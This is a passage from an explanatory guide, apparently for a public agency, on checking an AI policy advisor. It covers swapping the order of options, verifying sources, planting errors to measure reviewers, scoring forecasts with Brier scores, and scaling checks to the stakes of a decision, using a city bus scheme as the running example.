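The agency also needs to reverse the order of the options. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were biased by position, so they ran every AI judgement twice, with the debaters swapped the second time. If an advisor prefers whichever bus scheme comes first in the request, an official could influence the recommendation without meaning to.

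This step is cheap because software can run it overnight. It measures stability, not correctness.

### Step 6: check every source

A clerk or a program can check whether each source exists, which is worth doing because published government papers have contained invented citations. But a specialist has to read the relevant passage to decide whether it supports the claim, because real passages in the dermatology experiment often seemed to support wrong answers.

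Software that matches quotations to their sources, as in the first debate experiment, would save time. It can confirm that an evaluation contains the words "attendance rose by four points", but it cannot show that, in the next paragraph, the evaluators attribute the rise to a change in school hours.

How an agency presents evidence may affect how much of it people read. Warren and colleagues put the documents in the same window as the AI's verdict, and 64% of people opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that only provided links, between 10% and 28% of people clicked them. The tasks differed, so the layout may not explain the whole gap. Still, an agency could easily show reviewers the claim beside the relevant passage and hold back the AI's explanation until they have decided.

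If time is short, the reviewer should first read the sources behind the recommendation, then a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because an advisor, or an official, might be careful only with the prominent citations.

### Step 7: plant errors to measure the reviewers

The department can test its own reviewers by planting errors in the papers they review, as the medical journals did. Somebody outside the review team should plant the errors and leave some papers unaltered, so that the department can also count false alarms. Staff should know that the tests happen but not when, and the department must keep a register of altered papers so that none reaches a minister.

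Suppose that the department plants 30 serious errors, each in a different paper, and the reviewers find 12. Their detection rate is 40%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the plausible range for the true rate:

range = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.4, n = 30 and z = 1.96, the 95% range is about 25% to 58%. The department would need to plant roughly 90 errors to narrow this to about 10 points either side.

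If 10% of ordinary papers contain a serious error and reviewers find 40% of those errors, about 6% of all papers pass review with a serious error. That figure ranges from 4.2% to 7.5% across plausible detection rates.

The department might also check 60 of the advisor's papers against the answer key and find no serious errors. That result would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in 60 papers is (1 − r)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when r is 4.9%.

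This calculation assumes that the check catches every error. If the department relied on its ordinary reviewers, who find only 40% of errors, finding none in 60 papers would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%. That upper limit would be almost 20% if the reviewers' detection rate were at the bottom of its plausible range. Without the planted errors, the department would have no way of knowing how many errors its reviewers miss.

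Planted errors may not resemble real ones. Litvak discarded a first batch of errors because the AI systems found nearly all of them, and says that nobody knows how the final set compares with the errors in real papers. The department can reduce this problem by copying mistakes from its own corrections and audits, and by reporting results for each type of error separately.

| Type of planted error | Found by reviewers | Found by an AI checker | Found by either |
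|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Source that doesn't support the claim | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Missing option | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Total | 12 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

All these numbers are illustrative. If half the errors in the department's real papers are missing options, 30% are unsupported claims and 20% are wrong figures, reviewers would detect 30% of them instead of 40%. About 7% of papers would then pass with a serious error. Any estimate of the real mix will be uncertain too, because it comes from errors that somebody eventually noticed.

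The AI checker in the table finds far more than the reviewers do, so an agency might reasonably ask why people should check at all. In a study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini, a fairly small model, was right on 68.9% of the questions, while the majority answer from human raters was right on 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9%. Someone who always knew which to trust could therefore have reached about 78%, but choosing by stated confidence gave only 69.3%.

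Those raters were members of the public. A department's specialists may add more, and the department can use the planted errors to find out. Where the AI checker is clearly better, as with wrong figures in this example, it should do the first check and people should investigate what it flags. The department can then use the time saved to look for missing options, which both people and the AI checker are bad at finding.

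With both kinds of checker, only 7 of the 30 planted errors go undetected, all of them missing options. If real errors resemble the planted ones, the share of papers that pass with a serious error falls from 6% to 2.3%. An AI checker from the same developer as the advisor could miss the same errors, and one from another developer may still rely on the same faulty web page. Adding models helped in both experiments with AI critics, but no number of them caught the seven omissions in Litvak's papers. The department should choose checkers by how many errors each one catches that the others miss, taking its false alarms into account.

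### Step 8: record forecasts and score them later

Each forecast needs a number, a date and a rule for deciding whether it came true. "Costs should remain manageable" has none of these. A usable forecast would be "There is an 80% chance that the scheme will cost less than £7 million in its first year", provided the department has said which accounts it will use.

The Brier score is a common way to mark probabilities:

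Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the average squared difference between the advisor's probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the advisor gives an 80% chance that costs stay below £7 million, a 60% chance that attendance rises by at least one point and a 30% chance that the bus operator asks to renegotiate. Only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, so the score is about 0.16.

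Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25, which makes a useful minimum standard. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges' confidence in their own answers scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser, so the judges with a single adviser would have scored better by always answering 50%.

A score based on three forecasts is very weak evidence of an advisor's accuracy. Even if an advisor is right to give each of 50 separate events a 70% chance, about 35 should happen, but anything from 29 to 41 would be unremarkable. The department should therefore add forecasts that it can check within weeks, such as next month's passenger numbers. It should also have officials forecast the same events, and compare both sets of forecasts with a simple rule, such as "the same as last year".

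A good warning can prevent the event it predicts. If the advisor warns of a driver shortage and the city hires early, the forecast may look wrong. It helps to ask for conditional forecasts, such as "if the city hires no more drivers by June, there is a 70% chance of cancelled services in September". The department should score such a forecast only if its condition holds.

Because the advisor may change before the results arrive, the department should label every forecast with the model, settings and documents used to make it. The department can compare a new version with the old one on short-term forecasts before relying on the new one for long-term forecasts. The support for this step comes mostly from Goldman's argument about track records and from the arithmetic, since none of the agency trials described earlier tracked how the advice turned out.

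### Matching the checks to the stakes

A full test takes a lot of staff time. If three assessors each spend two hours on 60 papers, the marking alone takes 360 hours, or about ten weeks of one person's time. For a department that produces 600 papers a year, this comes to 36 minutes for each paper it produces. The department can save time by starting with the repeated runs and the check that sources exist, and stopping if the advisor does badly on either. When the developer releases a new version, the department can repeat those two steps immediately, then repeat the rest of the test if the results change.

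The checks on each individual paper are a separate cost, and their depth should depend on the decision. A simple calculation gives a starting point:

value of a check = chance of a serious error × extra share of errors the check catches × loss from an error that gets through − cost of the check

Suppose 10% of papers contain a serious error, and a specialist review costs £1,500 and catches an extra 30% of those errors. If a mistake about free bus travel would waste £2 million, the review is worth £60,000 before subtracting its cost. For a decision that could lose only £10,000, the review is worth £300, so the department should skip it. The break-even point is a possible loss of £50,000. The department can estimate the detection rates from the planted errors, and should repeat the calculation using the low and high ends of their ranges as well as the middle.

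A budget can be a poor guide to the size of the loss. If changing one sentence in a letter causes 200,000 people to overpay by £5 each, they lose £1 million in total. Some losses also shouldn't be measured in money, particularly when somebody could lose their home or liberty through a decision they can't easily appeal.

| Decision | Example | Checks before anyone acts |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss, easy to reverse | Dates for a public meeting about buses | Confirm the sources and the main figures |
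| Large loss, or many people affected | Free bus travel across a city | List the options first, read the main sources, use a second reviewer and an AI critic |
| Severe harm to individuals, or very hard to reverse | Automatic rules for stopping benefits | Add outside specialists who rebuild the main estimates, a written case for another option and a small trial where possible |

Delay can also do harm. If two more weeks of checking would postpone a useful bus scheme and lose £20,000 in benefits, the department should add that to the £1,500, but the specialist review is still worthwhile. During a flood, waiting a day could do more harm than acting on an imperfect paper. The minister might then choose the option that is easiest to reverse and note what nobody has checked yet, while the reviewers continue.
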